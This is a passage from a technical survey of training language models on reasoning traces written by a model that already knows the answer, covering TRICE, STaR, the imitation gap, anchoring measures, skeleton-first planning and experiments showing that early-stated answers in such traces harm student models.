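Steps 2 and 3 form a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the exact posterior, provided the model changes slowly. A trace is replaced after $1/p(y \mid x)$ visits on average. That is between two and three visits for the solver with methods A and B, but 200 for a problem the model solves once in 200 attempts. Hinted traces therefore last longest on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones hints were meant to help with.

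Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a Google model, training only a learned prompt and not the model's weights. Average accuracy over 27 reasoning tasks was 72.8 percent with TRICE and 62.0 percent with STaR, which retries failed problems with the answer added as a hint. On grade-school word problems, the scores were 74.7 and 53.5 percent. But sampling several traces without showing the model the answer, then training on the correct ones, reached 77.9 percent on those problems, so hints were not needed there.

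They also tried to train the hinted writer itself to produce posterior samples. In some runs, its traces shrank until they were empty. With more careful tuning, it learned to write what the answer-blind model would have written, including the wrong steps, and then add the right answer. In one run, the two models' distributions differed by about 0.61 nats (a unit of divergence) over all of the working and by 42.5 nats over the final answer. Reasoning can therefore look almost exactly like answer-blind reasoning and still have no connection to its conclusion.

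Zhou and colleagues keep the hinted writer but try to correct for it. They train it on existing reasoning traces with the answer added to the prompt, partly to stop it from taking shortcuts such as leaking the answer into the trace. Then they have it write eight traces per problem and weight each one by

$$\frac{p(r \mid x)}{h(r \mid x, y)} \cdot p(y \mid x, r).$$

The fraction is small for a trace that is much more likely given the answer than without it, such as one that opens by guessing 75. In theory, these weights turn samples from $h$ into samples from the posterior, but the fraction is a product over thousands of tokens and varies wildly, so the group replaces it with its per-token geometric mean. This greatly weakens the correction. If each of 2,000 tokens is 1 percent less probable without the answer, the true fraction is about two in a billion, while the mean is 0.99. The mean can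 still rank traces of the same problem, and in the main experiments the group kept the highest-ranked of the eight alongside the original trace.

A four-billion-parameter student model averaged 55.7 percent on mathematics tests when the writer of its training traces had seen the answers and 48.2 percent when the writer had not. Plain distillation on the original traces gave 51.4 percent. A writer that has seen the answers can evidently supply good training data when it has learned from suitable traces and its output is ranked and checked.

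However, weighting can't restore what the writer leaves out. If the writer always uses method B, there are no traces of method A to weight. Wen and colleagues describe a related problem with penalties that keep the hinted writer close to the answer-blind model. These penalties discourage traces that are improbable under the answer-blind model, but they don't ensure that the hinted writer covers everything that model is likely to do. As a result, a student may not be trained on situations it will actually encounter. Wen and colleagues therefore draw some traces with the answer and some without, and reweight both. This beat the best comparable method by 2.3 percent in their tests.

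### The imitation gap

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents ran into the same problem earlier. An agent often learns by copying an expert that can see more than the agent can, such as a route planner with the full map. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between the expert's behaviour and the agent's the "imitation gap".

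In one of their examples, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with its goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. The expert sees the whole corridor and walks straight to the goal. The agent should instead pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn round if the goal isn't there. But the expert never turns round, so a student learning from it has no example of turning round. A student that imitates the expert perfectly steps left or right at random until it gets close to an end.

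Let $o$ be what the student sees, $s$ the full situation and $a$ an action. Weihs and colleagues prove that the best imitator averages the expert's behaviour over every situation that looks the same to the student:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right].$$

A student that averages an expert's good actions can end up acting badly. Another of their examples has four doors. The first gives 1 point to anyone who enters the right code, which the student could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2. The expert knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. A student that imitates the expert without knowing which door that is opens one of those three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average.

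Turning round in the corridor is a correction, and the expert never demonstrates it because the expert doesn't need to. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes this as a general failure in which an expert that sees everything never demonstrates exploration. A writer with the answer key is in much the same position. It can add a wrong turn if its prompt calls for one, but the answer key determines where that wrong turn ends.

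The comparison with mathematics is imperfect. According to *RAIL* (2026), a student can match its teacher exactly if the teacher's extra information doesn't help predict the teacher's action once we know what the student sees. A mathematics problem meets this condition in principle, because the answer follows from the problem. A strong enough student could work out the 75 dollars, whereas the agent in the corridor couldn't work out which way to go however long it thought. But a weaker student that has to write "Suppose the price was" and then choose a number is no better off than that agent. How much a trace written in hindsight misleads the student should therefore depend on how much the student can work out between one token and the next.

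The student may also trust its own text too much. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a sequence model can treat its own actions as evidence about the world if it learned from an expert who had information the model lacks. For example, if the expert knows which door is good, the expert's choice of a door is evidence that the door is good. The model can then treat its own choice as the same evidence, even though it chose without that knowledge. This suggests that a student trained on reasoning traces by writers who knew the answer could learn that any confident proposal in a trace is probably right, which would give it less reason to check.

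### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues use three measures of anchoring, their term for how much a known response shapes the reasoning written for it. In these measures, $y$ stands for the whole response.

Lexical anchoring measures how much of the response's vocabulary appears in the trace. For content words $w$ that are in the response but not in the query,

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min(n_r(w),\, n_y(w))}{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\, n_y(w)},$$

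where $n_r(w)$ and $n_y(w)$ count the word in the trace and the response, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much more certain a model becomes about the next token of the trace when it can see the response. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty,

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\left[H(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\right].$$

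To save computation, the group evaluated this at five points in each trace.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the response is to predict after reading the trace. If $\ell(y \mid c)$ is the average log-probability per token of the response in context $c$, then

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x, r) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the response takes 2 bits per token to encode given the query alone and 1.8 bits given the trace as well, the score is 0.1.

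Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, wrote the polished responses to the group's 10,000 chatbot queries through repeated rounds of drafting, scoring and merging. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote reasoning leading to each response under different instructions. In the neutral prompt, the group asked for reasoning that connects the query to the response. In a suppression prompt, they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and in a stronger version they added threats. The group scored 5,000 traces per method. On the scale below, 0 is roughly the level of traces written without seeing the answer, and 50 is the middle of the four methods.

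| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the writer to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it. They call this explanation a hypothesis and have not looked inside the model to test it.

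The evidence for the increase is also weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of seeing the response. On the unscaled trajectory measure, in hundredths, answer-blind traces scored 2.3, neutral ones 31.5 and suppressed ones about 34.7, so seeing the response accounts for most of the dependence and suppression adds a little. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the stronger suppression prompt raised the scaled score by only 1.6 percent, compared with 10.9 percent on the first. Two other methods in the appendix with suppression labels scored slightly below neutral, at 30.4 and 29.9, though their traces made the response easier to predict. An earlier measure also seemed to show an increase, but most of it disappeared when the group recalibrated the measure against answer-blind traces, and they retired the measure. It is safer to conclude that suppression instructions fail to remove the dependence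 than that they reliably increase it. This is relevant to the method of Lin and colleagues, who instruct the model to write a monologue that reads as "a genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery".

The measures have limits too. A high probabilistic score isn't a fault in itself, because a good derivation should make its answer easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring compares amounts of uncertainty, which can stay the same while the choices change. The solver's uncertainty between methods A and B is 0.88 bits without the answer and 0.93 bits under the exact posterior, so a perfect Bayesian writer would score slightly below zero at that step, even though the more likely method has changed. The writer that always uses B would score 0.88. However, Peng and colleagues also compared the full next-token distributions and found the same broad order. Seeing the response changed the distributions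 least for skeleton-first traces, more for neutral ones and most for suppressed ones.

Their task is also an extreme case, because chatbot queries have many acceptable responses and no student could work out from the query which examples or phrasing Qwen3-Max had chosen. That choice accounts for some of the large difference from answer-blind traces. The difference might be smaller for problems with a single answer.

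### Planning the reasoning before writing it

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues have the writer first produce a skeleton, a list of typically 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of the operation without its result. The description can be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the skeleton into a full trace.

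This lowered all three measures, as the table shows. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also rated these traces as more self-contained and less driven by the response than neutral ones. Fine-tuning a writer on the format improved the ratings further. Students trained on skeleton-first traces did better than those trained on neutral or suppressed traces.

But the response stays in the prompt at both stages. The group's information bound makes the consequence clear:

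$$I(y; r \mid x) \leq I(y; S \mid x) + I(y; r \mid x, S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, and $S$ is the skeleton. The first term on the right can be small, since the tags for 12 steps, with eight options per step, can carry at most 36 bits. The second term covers whatever the writer takes from the response while expanding the skeleton, and nothing limits it. The group did not report the obvious test, which is to hide the response at the second stage. They did swap in a different response and regenerate the traces. A score for how much the content words changed was 0.903 for neutral traces and 0.856 for skeleton-first ones, a small improvement.

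Skeleton-first traces also reveal more about the response early on. The first tenth of the trace made the response easier to predict by 0.035 bits per token, about twice as much as in neutral traces, although by the end skeleton-first traces revealed less than neutral ones. Planning from the response seems to shape the trace from the start.

The "backtrack" tag is a problem for self-correction because the writer places it in the skeleton before writing the step that is supposed to fail. When the writer expands the skeleton, it has to produce a failure at that point. The correction is therefore still planned in advance, even if the trace depends less on the wording of the response.

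### When hindsight is legitimate

Knowing the answer in advance does little harm to a justification, because a reader can still check that each line follows from the last. Textbook authors know the answers to their exercises, and readers don't trust their proofs any less for it. Hindsight does more harm to a record of a search. A trace can prove that 75 is right but misrepresent how someone would find it, including which method to try first, when to doubt a result and when to give up.

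The same division exists within a single correction. In the shop problem, a reader can verify that 73.33 leads to 64.53 and that this isn't 66, but can't verify from the trace that a solver without the answer would have stopped to check there. If the student learns how to do the check, the writer's knowledge of the answer has done no harm. But if it learns when to check from a writer that already knew which results were wrong, it has learned from a signal it won't have when it solves problems on its own.

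One compromise is to limit how much the writer uses the answer. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which trains agents using a teacher that has information hidden from them, describes a trade-off in which a teacher that uses more of this information performs better but is harder to copy. Its solution is to keep the teacher within a fixed distance of how it would act without the information. The developer has to choose that distance, and setting it to zero makes the extra information useless.

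Another approach is to keep the answer out of the writer's prompt and search harder. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) takes a failed trace, picks a step, samples different versions of it and lets the model continue from there. It uses the answer key only to check the results. With the same number of completed traces, this solved 37 percent more problems than plain repeated sampling, and up to twice as many among the hardest. It cost 39 percent more per problem attempted but 30 percent less per usable trace. Hints are still cheaper on problems where even this search finds nothing, but a student is also least able to reproduce what the writer did on those problems.

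## What does a model learn from correct traces written towards a known answer?

A model trained on traces written with the answer known might learn the useful steps and nothing harmful from the rest. Lee and colleagues tested this by having one model write traces for the same problems with and without the answer, then training a copy of that model on each set of traces.

### A matched comparison

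The model was Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for a reasoning trace that arrives at it. The group sampled two traces per problem under each prompt, kept the first that ended in the right answer, and used only the 935 mathematics problems that had a correct trace from each prompt. They fine-tuned on each set with the same recipe and three random seeds. The scores below are average percentages.

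| Test | Answer-blind traces | Hindsight-written traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | −4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | −16.2 |
| Minerva (university-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | −10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | −27.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | +2.6 |
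| MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | −0.8 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500 before this training. Training it on traces it had written without seeing the answer left its score about the same, while training it on traces it had written knowing the answer lowered its score by 16 points. The experiment therefore measured damage to an ability the model already had. It also used only problems the model could solve unaided, for which hints would be unnecessary.

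The hindsight-written traces were shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters compared with 24,700 for the answer-blind traces. To test whether length explained the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its hindsight-written partner, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained a student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0 percent, so length wasn't the cause.

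The result was similar for programming. Here the answer was a reference solution, and the group kept only traces whose programs passed every test. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the student trained on hindsight-written traces scored 58.8 percent, while the student trained on answer-blind traces scored 68.3 percent. The difference ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across training runs. A verbatim piece of the reference solution appeared in 92.1 percent of the hindsight-written traces, compared with 12.2 percent of the answer-blind ones.

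Lee and colleagues say the penalty is missing on multiple-choice tests because the model selects an option and needs to derive little. That is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level questions often take several steps to work out. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 percent on it in their setup, whereas Peng and colleagues measured 58.1 percent. If the model was already reasoning less in Lee and colleagues' setup before training, there was less reasoning for bad training to damage.

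When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on hindsight-written traces for chatbot queries, its GPQA-Diamond score fell to 49.5 percent and its AIME 2025 score fell from 70.0 to 33.3. But they didn't report either score for a student trained on answer-blind traces. Some of the fall, perhaps most of it, may come from training a mathematical reasoner on chat data rather than from the hindsight.

### Seeing the answer and being told to reach it

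Lee and colleagues call their study a "one-bit experiment", but its two prompts differ in two ways. One prompt both contains the answer and tells the writer to reach it. To separate these two differences, they kept the answer visible and changed the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 score | Loss against answer-blind traces |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
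| Derive from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Neutral prompt, "final-check" | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral prompt, "out-of-band" | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore came from the request to reach the answer. The exact size of the remaining harm is uncertain, because the group trained the two neutral versions with a memory-saving variant of the recipe. An answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2 percent in a single run. Compared with that score, the last two losses would still be small, at 2.5 and 1.9 points.

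This complicates the case against writing traces with the answer known. A model given the answer but not told to aim for it may simply solve the problem as usual. That differs from being told to conceal the answer. Peng and colleagues' prompt not to reveal the answer until the end raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score only from 33.3 to 35.0 percent, and it lowered a larger model's from 56.7 to 52.5. Lee and colleagues' second prompt also postpones the answer, but it asks for a fresh derivation. The problems Lee and colleagues used had derivations for the model to find, which chatbot queries often lack.

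*Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) builds a training method around a similar instruction. A teacher first writes a brief solution with a candidate answer, which may be wrong. Separate calls then expand each step, with a prompt to derive the step from the problem before comparing it with the candidate. In the paper's example, the equation is $\sqrt{(x-1)^2} = 2$ and the candidate is $x = 3$. A writer asked to explain that answer can substitute 3, find that it works and miss the other solution, $x = -1$.

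Students trained on these expanded solutions beat students trained on the teacher's ordinary reasoning in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.3 points. The method also uses several calls per problem and produces more detailed text, so we can't attribute the gain to the instruction alone. The results do show that a writer given the answer can produce better training data than a single call without the answer.

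### An answer that appears too early

A writer told to reach 75 dollars in the shop problem might begin, "The original price should be 75 dollars, so let's see how." Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern. For a trace $c$, let $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ be the point at which the final answer first appears, as a fraction of the trace's length. The early-answer rate of a collection $C$, which they call the answer-first rate, is

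$$\mathrm{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{pos}(c) < 0.2\right],$$

the share of traces in which the answer appears within the first fifth. It was 47.4 percent for the hindsight-written traces and 26.6 percent for the answer-blind ones. The second figure isn't zero, presumably because a number such as 2 can turn up early for unrelated reasons, and because a solver can finish an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the trace checking. With the instruction to derive from scratch, the rate was 36.0 percent.

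The student trained on hindsight-written traces learned to state its answer early, even on MATH-500, where it had no answer to look at. Its final answer appeared in the first fifth of the trace 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for the other student and 38.7 percent for the untrained model. On the 387 problems that all three solved, the two students still differed by 9.4 points. However, the first student also wrote longer traces, so a fifth of its trace covers more text. When "early" means within a fixed number of characters instead, the difference shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

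When the student got a problem wrong, its final answer had appeared early in the trace 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 44.7 percent when it got one right. The higher figure comes from only 62 traces. The training data could have encouraged the student to stick with early wrong answers. In a trace written with hindsight, an early answer that is also the final answer is always right, so any later check confirms it. The student would have seen few traces in which later working changed an early answer. Lee and colleagues did not count checks or corrections, so this explanation is untested.

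The same student was also trained on shorter traces but wrote longer ones, averaging 17,900 characters against 13,900. On 7.4 percent of problems it reached a limit of about 33,000 tokens without giving an answer, compared with 0.4 percent for the other student. On problems that both students answered, the one trained on hindsight-written traces was still 9.5 points less accurate, so unfinished traces explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

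To find out which traces did the damage, Lee and colleagues divided the 935 hindsight-written ones into 438 with an early answer and 497 without. Training on the first group gave a score of 64.2 percent, and on the second 86.2. The first group might have contained worse problems to learn from, so they also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same two sets of problems. Those students scored 94.0 and 94.8 percent. Allowing for that small difference, early answers cost

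$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 21.2$$

points in this run and 16.9 on average over three runs.

They then deleted the line in each of the 438 traces where the answer first appeared. The typical cut was 302 characters, about 1.4 percent of the trace. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 88.8 percent, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost by training on early-answer traces. The comparison uses the lowest of three scores for the uncut traces (the highest was 71.8), so the usual recovery may be smaller.

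Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to rationalization in general, which skips the search for an answer. The deletion suggests a narrower fault, which is stating the answer before any working supports it. The rest of those traces came from the same writer under the same instruction, and students could learn from most of it without much harm. Fine-tuning on early answers makes the student more likely to write one on new problems, where it can only guess, and its later text then builds on the guess. Even so, students trained on traces without an early answer scored 8.6 points lower than those trained on the answer-blind partners, so deleting the early answer doesn't undo all of the damage.

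### Other models, and the cost of rescuing failures

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. The table gives MATH-500 scores and, in the second column, how much the early-answer rate rose when the writer was shown the answer and asked to reach it.

| Model | Rise in early-answer rate | Before training | Answer-blind traces | Hindsight-written traces | Loss |
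|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
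| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The rise and the loss have a correlation of 0.96. For four of the models, the group recorded a prediction before training and was off by 0.2 to 5.4 points. Developers could therefore screen a writer by sampling its traces before paying for any training. But with only eight models, the correlation is uncertain (the 95 percent interval is 0.79 to 0.99), and most of the scores come from a single training run. The group left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise (45.5 points), because both of its students fell to under 5 percent accuracy.

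Hindsight-written traces also did harm when they came from a different model family. Qwen3-8B scored 79.2 percent after training on Nemotron's hindsight-written traces and 94.0 percent after training on its answer-blind ones. With GLM as the writer, the scores were 82.8 and 93.0 percent. A much smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, lost an average of 6.9 points from Qwen3-8B's hindsight-written traces, but its three runs varied widely, with losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and a gain of 0.2.

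Few developers would show the writer every answer. STaR gives the answer as a hint only on problems the writer first failed. When Lee and colleagues imitated this procedure, hinted traces made up 45.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's training set and lowered its score by 4.0 points compared with leaving those problems out. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share was 27.6 percent and the drop was 1.5 points. Multiplying each model's loss in the main experiment by its share of hinted traces predicts drops of 7.4 and 2.0 points, so these traces did less harm than that experiment suggests. Lee and colleagues think the problems solved with hints also taught the students something new, which was Zelikman and colleagues' reason for including them.

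The DeepSeek model still rose from 79.6 to 90.7 percent when it trained on the set that included hinted traces, but it reached 92.2 percent when it trained without them. A developer who had looked only at the first gain would have concluded that the hints worked.

### Where writing backwards has helped

Several groups report that training on reasoning written towards a known answer helps, and part of the disagreement is about what they compare it with. Yu and colleagues included a baseline named after Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned traces. They don't specify which of the original conditions it reproduces, but it is presumably the one with the answer shown. They used two newer teachers and two students that were not reasoning models. Students trained on the baseline's traces beat the untrained students in all 16 comparisons, but did worse than students trained on ordinary teacher traces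 in 14. If both results hold, traces written towards a known answer can improve a student, but usually by less than ordinary teacher traces do.

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reinforce. For such problems, *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the model the answer, asks it to explain, and uses the explanation in place of a successful attempt. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, this worked better than training on solutions written by experts.

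They argue that a useful trace has two properties. The model should already find it fairly probable, because the benefit of a training step shrinks as the trace becomes less familiar. The trace should also raise the probability of the right answer $y$, so they prefer trace $r_1$ to $r_2$ when

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_1) > \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_2).$$

A model's own explanation can beat an expert's on the first property and the model's failed attempts on the second.

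But a trace that opens with the answer can do well on both. In the shop problem, guessing 75 from 35 whole-dollar prices has a probability of 1 in 35, which lowers the trace's log-probability by only about 3.6, a small drop over thousands of tokens. Once the trace contains "75", the right answer is almost certain. Lee and colleagues' deletion experiment suggests that one such line can cause most of the harm. Reinforcement learning offers some protection that plain fine-tuning doesn't, because the model keeps making its own attempts and habitually guessing wrong would earn no reward.

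#### Open-ended writing

A story has no answer key, and its author rarely records how it came about. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start from a finished text and search for a plan that could have led to it:

1. A model drafts a plan for the text.
2. It rewrites one segment of the plan in several ways, with the finished text in view.
3. The search keeps whichever version makes the finished text easiest to predict, and moves on to the next segment.

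The group made 20,000 such traces, mixed them with about 17,000 ordinary ones on mathematics, code and science, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model called DeepWriter. On a story-continuation test, DeepWriter scored 87.5, against 73.7 for a model trained without the 20,000 traces. But that model was also trained without the 20,000 pieces of writing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the good prose. For a cleaner comparison, the group trained a model on the same texts with the first drafts of the plans. It scored 84.5 on story continuation and 66.7 on academic and engineering writing, where DeepWriter scored 72.2.

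The search therefore improved the traces by making them reveal more about the finished text, which would score as stronger anchoring on Peng and colleagues' probabilistic measure. In writing, a plan that closely fits a good result may be exactly what a student needs. Many plans would work, so a student that settles on one early hasn't made an error, unlike a student that settles early on the wrong answer of 73.33 dollars.

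The prompts also asked for phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait, that's a bit". Without these phrases, the literature and arts score fell from 70.6 to 62.0, while scores for most other kinds of writing changed little. The drop is weak evidence about error detection, because language models did the grading and a phrase like "that's too straightforward" expresses a preference about a plot, which can't be checked the way a sum can. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that checking and backtracking substantially help reasoning models on mathematics but are rare in their traces for open-ended writing, where long reasoning helps only modestly.

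Peng and colleagues compared backward-written traces with ordinary ones on open-ended chatbot tasks. Students trained on a strong model's ordinary reasoning scored 45.2, and those trained on plain backward-written traces scored 44.0. With a second teacher, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. These losses are far smaller than those in mathematics. Students trained on traces written from a skeleton scored 48.2 with the first teacher and 39.6 with the second, so backward-written traces can work better than ordinary ones when the procedure is good, although the students' final responses may also have differed in quality.

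#### Commentary on a text the student can see

The largest gains come from *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Pre-training is the first and longest stage of a model's training, on large amounts of general text. The researchers gave documents to an existing model, asked it to simulate an expert's thoughts while analysing them, and added those thoughts to the training data. They then trained two eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with the added thoughts and one without. The model trained with the thoughts scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 19.2 percent for the other, even though it had seen only about a third as many documents. The researchers estimate that the method made training three times as data-efficient.

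Their result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' because the commentary comes after the document. Each training sample is $[d; t]$, where $d$ is the document and $t$ is the commentary. The student learns to predict the commentary with the document in its context, just as the writer had it, so nothing in the commentary depends on information that the student lacks. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), which extends backward-written reasoning to whole code repositories, describes the method as placing the thinking first. In that order, the student would have to predict an analysis of a text it had not yet read.

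The comparison model trained on plain documents without reasoning traces, and the commentary came from Qwen3-8B, a fully trained model, so much of the gain could be ordinary distillation. The group also tried a writer trained specifically to reconstruct the thinking behind a finished response. With this writer, the AIME 2024 score rose from 11.7 to 14.7 percent, but the score on a programming test fell from 64.6 to 57.3.

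#### A writer trained for the job

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues prompted a model to write the traces. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained a writer model instead. Given the conversation and the answer, the writer learned to restore the reasoning that Qwen models had originally produced, while a second model learned to tell restored traces from real ones. Wang then gave the writer 5,000 answers by Anthropic's Fable 5 to coding tasks, and trained student models on either the writer's traces or Fable 5's own.

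The evidence that the restored traces are better than the original reasoning is weak. Training on them gave higher scores, with 68.3 against 64.6 percent on HumanEval+ and 59.5 against 52.4 percent on MBPP+. But the HumanEval+ difference is only six problems out of 164. Each figure comes from one training run, and the student trained on Fable 5's traces went from 66.5 to 33.5 and back to 64.6 percent on HumanEval+ during training. Wang also advertises a service that sells restored traces.

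A second comparison in the same work found a difference that is harder to dismiss. Two writers received the same answers from an OpenAI model. Students trained on traces from Wang's writer scored 59.2 and 60.1 percent on the two tests, while students trained on traces from an existing reconstruction method scored 3.7 and 6.6 percent. Wang reports that the existing method's traces often restated the answer without deriving it, and that its students got stuck repeating sentences or rederiving the same result. Lee and colleagues also found early answers and traces that never finish. Because both writers saw the answers, seeing them can't by itself explain the difference.

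### False statements that outlast their retraction

A writer who has to connect a problem to a given answer may invent a fact or a step. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied what happens to false statements in traces that earn a reward. They trained six models by reinforcement learning on factual questions and extracted false statements from traces that ended in the right answer. In one illustration, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona but still correctly names it as the answer.

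For a false statement $f$ that a model wrote at checkpoint $t$, let $a_j(f)$ be 1 if the model at checkpoint $j$ picks $f$ from four options and 0 otherwise. With $T$ as the last checkpoint, the memorization score is

$$m(f) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} a_j(f) - a_t(f),$$

or how much more often the model chooses the statement after training on it. The average was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training set. It made almost no difference whether the model had taken the statement back. On trivia questions, retracted statements scored about 3.8 and the others 3.9. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions.

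All of these traces were written without knowledge of the answer, so the study doesn't show that knowing the answer adds false statements or makes them persist. The study applies to invented steps by analogy, because in both settings only the final answer determines whether a trace is used. Training then raises the probability of the false statement along with its retraction.

The analogy is weaker for mathematics. A model that learns a false fact about Everest can repeat it whenever someone asks about Everest, but the figure 73.33 is of no use outside the shop problem. The student might still pick up the mistaken rule behind the figure, that a 20 percent cut and a 10 percent tax make 10 percent off. It could become more likely to apply that rule even if the rule was later rejected in every trace it learned from. If it learned the rejection equally well, its final answers might not suffer.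 But when a question calls for a fact alone, without a trace, the model has no chance to retract a false one.

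## Does a teacher that sees the solution teach checking when it grades the student's own attempts?

A student can also write its own traces and have a teacher grade them token by token. The traces then contain the student's own mistakes, and a teacher with the solution could mark where the student should have caught each one. On-policy self-distillation provides this token-by-token grading without a stronger model. It uses a privileged teacher, which has information the student never gets. This teacher is a copy of the student with a worked solution added to its prompt.

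### How the grading works

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method, which works like this:

1. The student receives a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $y_1, \dots, y_T$.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the student, receives $x$ and a worked solution $s$. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
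3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Let $q_t(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, given $x$, $s$ and the attempt so far, and $p_t(v)$ the student's, given only $x$ and the attempt so far. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}.$$

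The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each training step changes the student's score for a token in proportion to $q_t(v) - p_t(v)$, so the student becomes less likely to produce a token if the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does.

In this method the teacher grades every token of an attempt, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt. Robert and Qader report that the original version needs one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens for the reinforcement learning baseline.

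Suppose a student working on the shop problem has correctly written "66 / 0.88 = 75" and gives "wait" a 20 percent chance of coming next (the probabilities are invented). The solution in the teacher's prompt contains the same line and then states the answer, so the teacher gives "wait" only 2 percent. Training therefore makes "wait" less likely at this point, which is reasonable because the student has made no mistake.

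But suppose the student has written "66 / 0.9 = 73.33". A good teacher would make "wait" more likely here, because 73.33 doesn't match the solution. A student trained by such a teacher could learn to reconsider when it has made a mistake. If the teacher makes "wait" less likely in both cases, the student only learns to write it less often.

### What a model writes with the solution in view

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first looked at how seeing a solution changes a model's own writing. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted its uses of ten words that signal uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table divides the average count of these words by the average response length.

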